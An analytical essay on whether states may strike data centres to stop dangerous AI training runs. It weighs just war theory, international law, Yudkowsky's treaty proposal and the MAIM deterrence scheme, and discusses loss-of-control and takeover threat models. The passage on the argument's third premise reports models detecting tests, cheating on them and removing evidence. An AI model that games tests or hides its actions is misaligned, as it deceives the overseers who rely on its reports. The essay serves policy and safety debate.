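# Judging force against AI training runs by the catastrophe it might prevent

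## Force, training runs and the meaning of proportionality

Some writers on AI and security think a state may use or threaten force to stop another country from building a dangerous AI system. Others think this would be plain aggression. The dispute belongs to the ethics and law of war, and most of its vocabulary comes from older arguments about self-defence, but AI development is a new target for force.

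### Training runs and loss of control

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Thousands of specialised chips process examples, measure how far the model's output falls from the target and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times over weeks or months. The chips sit in a data centre, a large building with heavy cooling and its own power supply. From the outside, a training run looks much like any other commercial computing.

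Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who expect a training run to produce it rely partly on the trend that models improve as developers use more computation to train them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, report a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computation behind a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. They also describe a faster route, in which developers build one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and copy it 10,000 times. The copies would design the next generation, which would design the one after. Even if research became only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The figures in this scenario are illustrative, and the benchmark trend does not show how far it will continue, so this is only an argument for taking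 the possibility seriously.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues its own ends and humans can no longer correct or stop it. It could happen slowly, as companies and armies hand over one decision after another, or because somebody releases a dangerous system on purpose. The case that matters most here is an accident in which automated research advances faster than its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let automated research run at full speed. They add that there may be no second attempt, and that in the worst outcome everyone dies.

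For this reason some writers have proposed that states be ready to strike data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to disable a rival's bid for superintelligence. They place bombing late in the escalation, after espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks, and think it would probably not be needed.

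### The mismatch objection

The simplest objection is that the response is out of proportion to the act. The engineers in a data centre are running a program, and they have not fired on anyone or crossed a border. A state that attacks them with missiles kills technicians and guards, and perhaps starts a war, over peaceful computing that has so far hurt no one.

Defenders of strikes reply that the force should instead be weighed against the catastrophe it might prevent. Both sides appeal to proportionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), philosophers widely agree that a war must be a proportionate means to a just cause, but they disagree considerably about the content of such principles.

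### The basic terms

An everyday example helps distinguish the terms. Ana and Ben are neighbours on a terraced street, and Ben keeps petrol in his garage.

A *just cause* is the kind of wrong or threat that must exist before anyone may resort to force. Ana has one if Ben sets out to burn down her house, but not if he only plays loud music, even if injuring him would make the whole street happier. In just war theory, the traditional account of the morality of war, only a few goods count as just causes, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide. Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* that a war without a just cause can be wrong even if it has the best overall outcome.

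*Necessity* is the requirement that no less harmful means would achieve the defensive aim. If Ana can stop Ben with a garden hose, she may not use a spade. McMahan points out in *Proportionate Defense* that an act can be unnecessary even when the alternative is slightly less likely to work, if the alternative would spare bystanders a great deal of harm.

*Proportionality* is the requirement that the harm done by resorting to force not be excessive. McMahan distinguishes it from necessity. To judge necessity, we compare the defensive act with other ways of averting the threat, and to judge proportionality, we compare it with doing nothing. In his example, a person who can escape a vicious pinch only by killing the pincher must put up with the pinch. Likewise, if Ana could save her doormat from Ben's lighter only by killing him, she would have to let it burn. If her children were asleep upstairs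 and the house was about to catch fire, most people would judge differently, even though Ben might flick the lighter in exactly the same way.

All of this applies outside war too. A British Royal Commission of 1879 allowed defensive force only where less violent means would fail and the resulting harm was not disproportionate. *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, reproduces the passage.

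It also matters who suffers the harm. A person is *liable to defensive harm* if, because of how he has acted, others would not wrong him by harming him to avert a threat. Ben is liable when he stands on the porch with a lighter, but his daughter asleep next door is not. McMahan therefore uses two limits. Narrow proportionality limits the harm that a defender may do to a liable person. Wide proportionality limits harm to everyone else, which a defender can justify only as the lesser evil, when it is needed to avert a substantially greater harm to people who are not liable either. Harm to a cleaner in a data centre falls under the wide limit, while the limit that applies to the engineers depends on whether the training run wrongs anyone.

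*Imminence* is the requirement that an attack be about to happen before anyone may use force against it. Ben's threat meets this requirement when he stands at Ana's door with a lit lighter. If Ana knocks the lighter out of his hand before the wood catches, she uses *pre-emptive force*, which is force against an attack that is about to begin. If she breaks into his garage and drains his petrol cans because he might turn on her next year, she uses *preventive force*, which is force against a danger that may arise later. A strike on a training run will usually be preventive, since the feared system does not yet exist and nobody can say with confidence when, or whether, it would escape.

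Finally, suppose that Ben means no harm but carelessly stores petrol for his business. If there is a one-in-twenty chance of an explosion that would kill forty people, the *expected harm* (the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability) is two deaths. The *precautionary principle* is the idea that a grave possible harm like this can justify protective action before anyone has proved that it will occur. The careless Ben resembles an AI developer far more closely than the arsonist does.

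### A whole war and a single attack

Lawyers and philosophers apply proportionality both to the resort to force as a whole (*jus ad bellum*) and to each attack within a war (*jus in bello*). A strike on a data centre would have to pass both tests.

For a single attack, a commander compares the civilian damage he expects to cause incidentally with the concrete and direct military advantage. The assessment for a resort to force is much broader. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, a study of the law of self-defence, Roscini (2026) includes damage to the target state, third states and the natural environment, totalled over the whole operation. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), for example, the International Court of Justice refused to assess American attacks on Iranian platforms separately from the larger naval operation they were part of.

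The two judgments can differ. A missile that destroys a remote data centre at night and kills three guards may look restrained as a single attack. But if the other state foreseeably responds by shelling cities, the decision to use force may still have been disproportionate.

Apart from any question of quantity, the data centre may not be a lawful target at all, because its computing is peaceful. According to Green and Waters's *Military Targeting in the Context of Self-Defence Actions* (2015), lawful self-defence must be directed at military targets. Roscini finds some room for exceptions in the law on resorting to force when hitting a civilian object is essential to halting an attack, but none in the law on conduct during war. So if a data centre is a civilian object, no amount of averted harm makes it a lawful target. Anyone defending a strike would have to show that the training run had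 made the building a military objective, which is easier to argue for a defence ministry's project than for a company's.

### Two yardsticks

The main disagreement is over what the force should be proportionate to. International law contains two answers, for different situations.

The first comes from the law of countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state tries to make a wrongdoing state meet its obligations. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, set the limit in Article 51 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility (not Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence). According to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, countermeasures "must be commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question.

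Courts and arbitrators do more than compare losses when they judge whether a countermeasure is proportionate. In one dispute, France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators considered the principle at stake as well as the money lost, and found the American response not clearly disproportionate. In another, Hungary abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube, which the International Court of Justice found disproportionate. In both cases the judges assessed the response to a wrong already committed. The commentary to the article also makes the limit partly independent of whether the measure was needed to secure compliance, so a state cannot justify a disproportionate countermeasure just by showing that nothing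 smaller would have worked.

Roberto Ago, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility, warned his colleagues against confusing self-defence with reprisals when he presented his 1980 report. He accepted a comparison between the injury suffered and the sanction for reprisals, but according to the Commission's *Summary record of the 1620th meeting* (1980), he thought it an error to look for proportion between an aggressor's action and the defender's. The defender's action could be judged only by its objective, "to repel an attack and prevent it from succeeding". In the report itself, which Roscini quotes, Ago added that a state facing a series of separate attacks may reply with one action on a much larger scale to put an end to them. However, he held that a small armed attack could not excuse a genuine act of aggression in return.

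In Ana's street, the difference is timing. If Ben has burned her fence and gone home, her claim is limited to the loss of the fence. While he is still on the porch with a lighter, her response is measured against the force needed to stop him.

Most legal scholars now side with Ago. Roscini explains that a strict matching rule could deprive a state of the only effective means of defending itself. The case law is mixed. In Oil Platforms the Court held that destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft was disproportionate to the mining of one American warship, which had not sunk and on which no one had died. The Court seems to have matched the response against the attack. Yet its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons declined to rule out even those weapons where a state's survival is at stake, which makes sense only if force is measured against its purpose. In *The inherent right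 to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum*, Kretzmer (2013) calls the two tests "tit for tat" and "means-end". He thinks the second is generally right, though the first may suit a response to a limited attack.

### Why just cause is also in dispute

A strike on a training run looks indefensible if it is judged by the injury already suffered, because there has been none. But a great deal of force may be proportionate to an act that looks harmless if the test is what is needed to halt the threat. Most lawyers already use this kind of test for self-defence, so the defenders' reply to the mismatch objection, which asks for the same kind of test, is less unusual than it sounds.

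Defenders of strikes need slightly more than Ago's version of proportionality. His test limits force to what is needed to halt an attack, and as Kretzmer observes, a test of this kind rests mainly on necessity. Whether the harm done outweighs the good achieved is a further question, which lawyers have rather neglected when discussing the resort to force. Defenders have to answer both questions, and their appeal to expected catastrophe bears mostly on the second.

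The larger difficulty comes before any question of proportionality. In the law of self-defence, an armed attack triggers the right to respond. Roscini insists that necessity and proportionality are requirements of the response, which one can assess only after establishing that an attack is occurring or, for lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence, imminent. Ago's generous measure applies only once the right to respond exists and cannot create it. In the case of the careless Ben, Ana may prove that forty lives outweigh a broken garage lock, but she still has to explain what entitles her to break it when Ben has attacked nobody.

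A critic can give up the crude form of the mismatch objection, accept that proportionality should be measured by the harm averted, and still hold that there is no just cause for force. Kretzmer remarks that disputes over proportionality in self-defence are usually about which ends force may legitimately serve, and the dispute over using force against data centres fits that description well.

The International Law Commission came close to the problem in 1980. Paul Reuter, one of its members, thought armed attack alone was too narrow a basis for self-defence. He imagined a state launching a satellite whose broadcasts stirred up unrest in another country, which then tried to destroy the satellite and claimed self-defence. According to the Commission's record, Reuter was not sure the broadcasts could be called an armed attack. At the next day's meeting another member, Stephen Schwebel, agreed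 with Ago that the Commission should not try to settle whether preventive self-defence was lawful.

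## The case for judging force by the harm it would avert

People who defend strikes on data centres usually begin with the danger and address the law of self-defence later. They argue that if a computation in one country might kill everyone in every other country, it hardly matters that the building where it runs looks peaceful.

### Airstrikes as treaty enforcement

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the risks of superintelligence. In a 2023 TIME article, he called for an international ban on large training runs. He wrote that the countries behind the ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should openly accept some risk of nuclear exchange. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that these countries should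 attack with conventional weapons, and go ahead even if a nuclear-armed state threatened to retaliate.

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the proposal in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI models into a limited number of data centres and allow them to run only under international supervision. His institute has published a draft treaty, and Article XII covers the use of force.

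Yudkowsky admits that such a treaty rests on force, and compares it with taxation. The state can jail people who refuse to pay tax, but anyone who knows the rules can pay and stay out of jail. Force behind an AI treaty should likewise be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He also writes bluntly about airstrikes so that no government has to guess whether the warning is serious. On one historical view he cites, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's politely worded warnings as conciliatory, and Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait.

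Yudkowsky's main example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks other countries should tell it sincerely that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If diplomacy fails, they should carry out the threat. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it would fare badly if it did, but he would run the risk rather than let one state break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth. He wants to keep the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and says a conventional missile is enough to destroy a data centre.

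The comparison with tax is weakest for a country like North Korea, which might never have signed the treaty, whereas a taxpayer lives under the law that taxes him. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most treaties bind only their signatories and that a threat to strike an outsider would be extraordinary. A clear warning has some moral weight because it gives the outsider a way to avoid being bombed. But it doesn't create a right to bomb, since a robber who says "your money or your life" is also predictable and avoidable. The right to enforce the ban on a country that never accepted it needs another basis, which for Yudkowsky is the danger that AI training poses.

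### The argument step by step

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A training run that could produce uncontrolled superintelligence puts people everywhere at risk of death, wherever the data centre is.
2. Those people have not consented to the risk and cannot move out of its way.
3. By the time the danger is obvious, it may be too late for anyone to act.
4. People whom others expose to a grave danger without their consent may defend themselves, or have a state defend them, while defence is still possible.
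5. So the force should be measured against the danger it would remove, and not against the computing it would interrupt.

Yudkowsky supports the first two premises by asking who gets hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would by default leave the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke also reaches people nearby, so cities and countries can make different rules about it and people can choose where to live. He says superintelligence is "a product that kills people standing on the other side of the planet", and only international agreements can deal with that, because a ban in one country would not protect its own residents.

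He supports the third premise by arguing that engineers normally learn by trial and error, and here they may not get a second trial. A system much more intelligent than its makers could hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He notes that the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them, and that some have written code that cheats on a test and then removed the evidence. If a superintelligence did the same, a state that waited for clear signs of an attack would wait too long. Defenders use this argument to answer the requirement of imminence. That requirement makes sense when the victim will still have time to act once the attack is about to begin, and they argue that a state would not have that time here.

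The moral case depends most on the fourth premise, which its holders discuss least. In the earlier example, Ben is careless with his petrol. If an explosion would destroy the whole town without warning, most people would let Ana break the lock and drain the cans, but far fewer would let her shoot Ben to get in. So someone who accepts that Ana may act early can still doubt how much she may do to a person who is only creating a risk.

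A rough calculation shows why the standard used to judge force matters. About eight billion people are alive today. If a strike killed 1,000 people and lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If the strike also carried a 1 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation that would kill ten million people, the expected deaths would rise to about 101,000, and the strike would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 80,000. Because many of the dead would not be liable to harm, McMahan's wide limit requires the benefit to be substantially greater than the harm. But even if the expected lives saved had to be a hundred times the expected deaths, the strike would need to lower the chance of extinction by only about one in 800.

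These figures are invented, but realistic ones would give much the same result, because the number of lives at stake outweighs nearly any harm the strike could cause. This alarms critics, because a very small probability can then justify a very large war. The calculation also depends on how much the strike changes the probability of extinction. A person could be almost certain that AI will kill everyone and still think that bombing a particular building would make no difference.

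### Whether the same premises would license private violence

None of the five premises mentions a treaty, and only the fourth mentions a state, which it gives as one option. A critic may ask why, if the danger justifies a missile, it would not also justify a frightened citizen throwing a petrol bomb. Opponents of AI regulation use this objection to discredit the whole position, arguing that a belief that leads to arson must contain an error.

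Yudkowsky replies first that a prediction about AI does not become false because somebody might use it to argue for violence. His main answer is that private violence would not stop AI. If the head of a leading laboratory decided to close it, the owners would replace him. If a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips. No single researcher has indispensable knowledge, and someone else would make the next discovery a few months later. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies does not cure cancer. He adds that movements committed to nonviolence succeed more often, and that attacks make the public and politicians less sympathetic to a cause.

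Several commenters on the essay disputed parts of this. One agreed that predictable enforcement is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it, noting that the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of norms the king had broken. Another suspected that the evidence for nonviolence is skewed, because violent movements that win tend to conceal or excuse their violence. A third thought killing puppies was a poor comparison, because the attacker presumably believed that Altman was helping to drive the race and that removing him would gain time, which is mistaken but less absurd.

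As things stand, Yudkowsky's answer is convincing. Several companies are competing at the frontier and there are buyers for every advanced chip, so an attack on one executive would only do harm. But if one project were far ahead and relied on a handful of people, the same reasoning would no longer rule out attacking them. A firmer answer needs a rule about who may use force. Traditional just war theory has one, called legitimate authority, which reserves the decision to go to war to those who can act for a political community. Yudkowsky offers a reason for such a rule when he says that people want force to come from a short list of known sources. They cannot live safely among an unknown number of self-appointed enforcers, even if one of them would succeed.

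His reply also limits what states may do. A government that bombs one foreign data centre while its own companies continue training is repeating, on a larger scale, something he considers futile. His argument supports force "to preserve a previously successful ban from disruption", so a ban must already exist and work nearly everywhere. The argument gives little support to a state that wants to strike a competitor during an AI race.

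### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction starts with countries racing to build superintelligence and does not assume that they have agreed to stop. They expect each great power to watch the others and disable any project that looks like a bid for sole possession of superintelligence, and they think the powers are already in this situation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument as a forecast that states will fear for their survival and therefore use force to keep rivals from racing ahead. The forecast could be correct without the force being justified, so the moral argument depends on whether the fear is reasonable.

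The three authors argue that acting against a rival's AI project is reasonable however the project turns out. In a passage that Mazarr quotes at length in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they write that other states' survival is threatened if the rival loses control of its AI, and also if the rival keeps control and the AI is powerful. On this view, a state does not need to know which will happen before it acts.

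Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone possessed superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could respond to them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Promises of good behaviour would not help, they argue, because Russia, for example, would never stake its existence on an American assurance. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their name for fully automated AI research. If a rival had a huge fleet of AIs doing this research, they think disruption would clearly be warranted. They say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave other states time to act.

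Besides threats, they want states to set out an escalation ladder, hold talks about red lines and accept inspections of data centres. They hope that fear of sabotage will push rivals towards agreements that each side can verify. They also stress that under MAIM a state disables a rival's project before any attack takes place, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, though most such action would be prevention.

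### Who the aggressor is

In a critique of MAIM for the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rival is only trying to preserve some balance of power, so a threat of sabotage can be a proportionate response. They grant that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt to strategic realities. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

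This reply at least addresses the right problem, since it tries to supply a just cause by treating the bid for dominance as the original wrong. But such a bid is hard to identify. A run meant to produce a better commercial model may look the same from outside as one meant to produce a decisive weapon, and a government may join the race only because it fears losing. If the United States and China are both racing, each can describe the other's project as aggression and its own sabotage as defence, and the argument provides no way to decide between them.

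The claim about norms is a prediction too. A state that struck before the norms had changed would be breaking the rules in force at the time, and the rules might change in the other direction. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he adds better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, a society that can withstand AI-related shocks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose to deter conflict by making a country's AI industry more resilient.

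Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War gets the lesson backwards. In his view, peace held because neither superpower could destroy the other's nuclear arsenal in a first strike, whereas MAIM would make the first strike a standing policy. The RAND critique had already warned that it would be very hard to tell when a rival's project had reached the critical point, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race and that, without MAIM, states would still be tempted to strike but would know less about the other side's limits.

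They are probably right that the temptation would exist anyway, but that doesn't show that announcing a policy of sabotage makes war less likely than announcing a policy of restraint. Neither side has evidence that settles this. The question also matters for proportionality. If a strike on one data centre makes every later project a target, any assessment of proportionality must include the harm from those later strikes as well as the damage from the first.

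### The CNAS report on Chinese data centres

In August 2026 the idea moved closer to ordinary defence planning with *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the competition between the United States and China. AGI means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and does not predict when it will arrive.

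Stokes recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes this as a call to begin preparing drills. Stokes has in mind a situation where a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first. The measures he wants the government to examine range from diplomacy through espionage and cyber operations to military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before China has AGI.

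He treats strikes as an extreme option. American agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the risk that the strikes would lead to a general war between the two countries. Press accounts quote him as saying that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in their relations. William Hartung was much harsher. Hartung, who analyses arms policy for a non-profit watchdog in Washington called the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centres over what they might or might not do in the future.

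The report also contains a good argument against going to war over AGI. CNAS denies that the first country to build it would automatically become dominant. That country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence at a competitive cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. If CNAS is right, the harm that a strike would prevent is much less certain than Hendrycks and Khoja suppose, while a war between two nuclear powers would be just as terrible.

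Another recommendation is that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This is sensible for a country that fears falling behind, but if the fear is that nobody can control the system, a stolen copy would only add a second uncontrollable system.

### Loss of control and domination by a rival

These arguments involve two different catastrophes. Either humans lose control of the AI, or the AI obeys its owners and they use it to dominate other countries. The CNAS report lists loss of control and new military capabilities as separate ways AGI could change the balance of power, but many defences of strikes switch between the two.

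Loss of control threatens the builder along with everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja note that if a state began an intelligence recursion, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern. So would its own citizens and leaders. This makes the danger larger, but it also gives diplomacy a better chance, because a government that came to believe in the danger would want to stop for its own sake. Yudkowsky points to nuclear non-proliferation, where the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility because neither expected to do well out of a nuclear war. If persuasion has a real chance of working, it is harder to show that force is necessary.

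Domination by a rival is a much older worry. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta, and the reasoning behind MAIM is similar. The builder expects to gain what its rival stands to lose, so explaining the danger gives it no reason to stop. Third countries may not care much who wins, or may prefer the builder. The harm also depends on what the winner would do with its power, which other states can only guess.

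TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which puts the case for MAIM to a general audience, is mainly about this second danger. It argues that rivals would intervene if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and it gives "to maintain strategic advantage" as one of the scheme's purposes. The first two premises of the argument for strikes do not fit such a case well, because they concern a danger to people everywhere and a contest for advantage mostly endangers whoever is losing.

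A state watching a rival's training run from outside may not know whether the rival will keep control, and it has something to fear either way. That is one good reason to consider loss of control and abuse of power together. The state's total expected harm is the probability of loss of control times the resulting harm, plus the probability that the rival keeps control and abuses its power times the harm from that abuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are justified in adding the two. But if the estimate includes human extinction, the first term will usually be far larger unless loss of control is very unlikely, so most of the case for force then rests on loss of control.

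If a state justifies force by the risk of losing control of an AI, the same reasoning applies to its own projects, because the danger is the same whichever country runs the computation. If the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre and continued an equally dangerous project at home, it would remove a competitor but leave its own population exposed to the same catastrophe. China could then use the same five premises to justify a strike on the American project.

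## The case against force before an attack is under way

Many lawyers and philosophers reject the fourth premise of the argument for strikes, which concerns acting while defence is still possible. They hold that a state may fight off an attack that has begun, and perhaps one that is about to begin, but that a feared future harm gives it no just cause for war, however large the harm might be.

### The Caroline and the UN Charter

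The usual legal test comes from the burning of the *Caroline*, a small steamboat, in 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers used the boat to bring them volunteers and supplies. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militiamen crossed the border, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid, which Britain called self-defence.

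Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the militiamen had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this standard, and a century later the Nuremberg Tribunal used Webster's words in judging Germany's invasion of Norway and Denmark. A strike on a training run would almost never meet this standard, because the computation lasts for weeks or months, which gives other states time to deliberate and to protest, negotiate or impose sanctions instead.

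Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. The ban on threats matters because Yudkowsky's treaty and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction both rely more on threats than on the use of force. The International Court of Justice reasoned in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat to use force is unlawful whenever the force itself would be. So a government cannot make an unlawful strike acceptable by announcing it in advance.

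The United Nations Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Under Articles 39 to 42, the Council may use force when it finds a threat to the peace and considers sanctions inadequate. A threat to the peace need not be an attack, so in principle the Council could order the destruction of a data centre.

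In 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, considered whether a state could act alone against a danger that was real but not imminent. Its example was a state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel accepted that a state may respond to an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It also set out the argument for acting earlier, which is that some harms are so great that nobody can risk waiting, and that early action may do less damage.

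The panel answered that a state with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorise force, there would be "by definition, time to pursue other strategies", such as negotiation and deterrence, and the state could raise the military option again later. To those impatient with this answer, the panel replied that the world is full of perceived threats, and that letting one state decide for itself which ones to attack would mean letting every state do so, which would be too dangerous.

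The panel objected to states deciding for themselves whether preventive force was justified, but it did not rule out such force. It thought the Council might have to act before a latent threat became imminent, but only after considering the seriousness of the threat, the purpose of the action, the alternatives, the scale of force and the likely consequences. According to Byrne's review of the 2007 essay collection *Preemption*, the political scientist Neta Crawford argues that preventive force undermines an international order based on law even when the Council approves it.

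The panel's procedure might work against North Korea, but not against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. Both are permanent members of the Council, and under Article 27 either can veto a decision to use force. A party to a dispute has to abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council is considering military action, so each could vote against a strike on its own data centre.

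The panel's claim about time is also doubtful here. It holds for a danger that grows slowly and visibly. But if automated AI research can get out of control soon after it starts, it might be too late to act by the time anyone recognised the danger as imminent. This objection does not affect the argument that allowing one state to use force in this way means allowing all states to do so.

### How lawyers disagree about imminence

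On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may defend itself only once an armed attack has occurred. Other lawyers think the word "inherent" preserves an older right of self-defence that covers imminent attacks. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argues that a state need not wait for the first bomb if an attack "appears reasonably imminent", and reports that a British Attorney General agreed. The United States went much further in its National Security Strategy of 2002. Cook (2010), another reviewer of *Preemption*, notes that the strategy used the language of pre-emption but that many people read it as a policy of preventive war.

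State practice is limited evidence of when force is lawful before an attack, because it is often unclear what right states were claiming. Israel struck Egypt first in June 1967, and the lawyer Michael Lewis argued that if Article 51 covered that strike, imminence must be broader than Webster's test. In reply, *Does the Six Day War Support "Elongated" Imminence?* (Opinio Juris, 2013) draws on Tom Ruys's study of Article 51 to point out that Israel did not claim to be acting in anticipatory self-defence. The strike is therefore weak evidence for a broader reading of imminence.

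All these readings concern how soon an attack must be coming, and all of them still require an attack. If developers lose control of an AI by accident, their state has not attacked anyone, and no one expected it to. A broader idea of imminence therefore helps a state somewhat if it fears conquest by a rival with superintelligence, but very little if it fears an accident. This is a problem for defenders of strikes, whose case rests mostly on the risk of an accident.

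### Walzer's marks of a sufficient threat

A defender of strikes could accept all this and conclude that the law should change. It is harder to answer the moral arguments against preventive war that way. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the best-known modern work of just war theory, Michael Walzer looks for a position between Webster's test and preventive war. He would allow a first strike at "the point of sufficient threat", which comes earlier than the imminent attack that Cook describes him as requiring. Such a threat has three features: "a manifest intent to injure", enough active preparation to make that intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly magnifies the risk.

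Walzer's model is the crisis before the 1967 war. That May, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a UN force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the war. But it could leave its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel had to mobilise reservists and could not keep them in uniform for long. He therefore considers the Israeli first strike "a clear case of legitimate anticipation", although no attack was imminent.

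A training run that might end in an accident does not meet the requirement of intent, because its developers want to sell a product or win a race, not to injure anyone. A project aimed at domination comes closer to meeting it, particularly if a government declared that it would use superintelligence to disarm its rivals. Even then, Walzer would require more than the declaration, because he thinks that leaders often rant and that boasting is not in itself a threat.

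It is less clear whether a data centre full of working chips meets Walzer's standard for preparation. It is active preparation for something, but Walzer is concerned with preparation that gives force to a hostile intent. He denies that the ordinary military build-up of an arms race is a threat "unless it violates some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". Under a treaty like Yudkowsky's, a secret data centre would violate such a limit, and the secrecy would be some evidence of its owners' intent. Without an agreement, the race between the United States and China looks like the kind of competition that Walzer expects states to live with.

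The strongest argument for a strike is that waiting is dangerous. Once a run has finished, its owners can copy the weights to other buildings and set the new system to work on its successor. A government could reasonably think that its chances of stopping the project were shrinking every week, much as Israel's position was deteriorating in 1967. It would still have to show that only force would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja's own timetable would leave time for talks and inspections first.

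Walzer requires all three marks, so the accidental case does not qualify. His more general formula does not cover it either. That formula allows states to use force against "threats of war" when failing to act would "seriously risk" their territorial integrity or political independence. Human extinction would end both, but a dangerous training run is not a threat of war.

Why should intent matter so much if the victims would be just as dead without it? Walzer's answer is that in a preventive war we kill soldiers who "may or may not represent a distant danger" and who were themselves doing nothing threatening. This reason applies better to an army in its barracks than to a training run. If the run really might kill everyone, the people operating it are doing something threatening, even though they mean no harm. Walzer's list therefore excludes the accidental case more firmly than his reason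 for the list justifies.

### Rodin on why self-defence needs a present wrong

David Rodin, an Oxford philosopher who works on the ethics of war, explains more fully what must have happened before anyone may use defensive force. In his chapter of *Preemption*, "The Problem with Prevention" (2007), he argues that neither self-defence nor good consequences can justify preventive war, as Byrne reports. He returned to the subject in 2026, after the United States went to war with Iran, on a podcast by Gildea, *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*

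Rodin starts from individual rights. Normally, two people each have a right not to be killed by the other. One may use defensive force only after the other has upset this symmetry by a wrongful act for which he is responsible. Until he commits such an act, he has the same protection as a passer-by.

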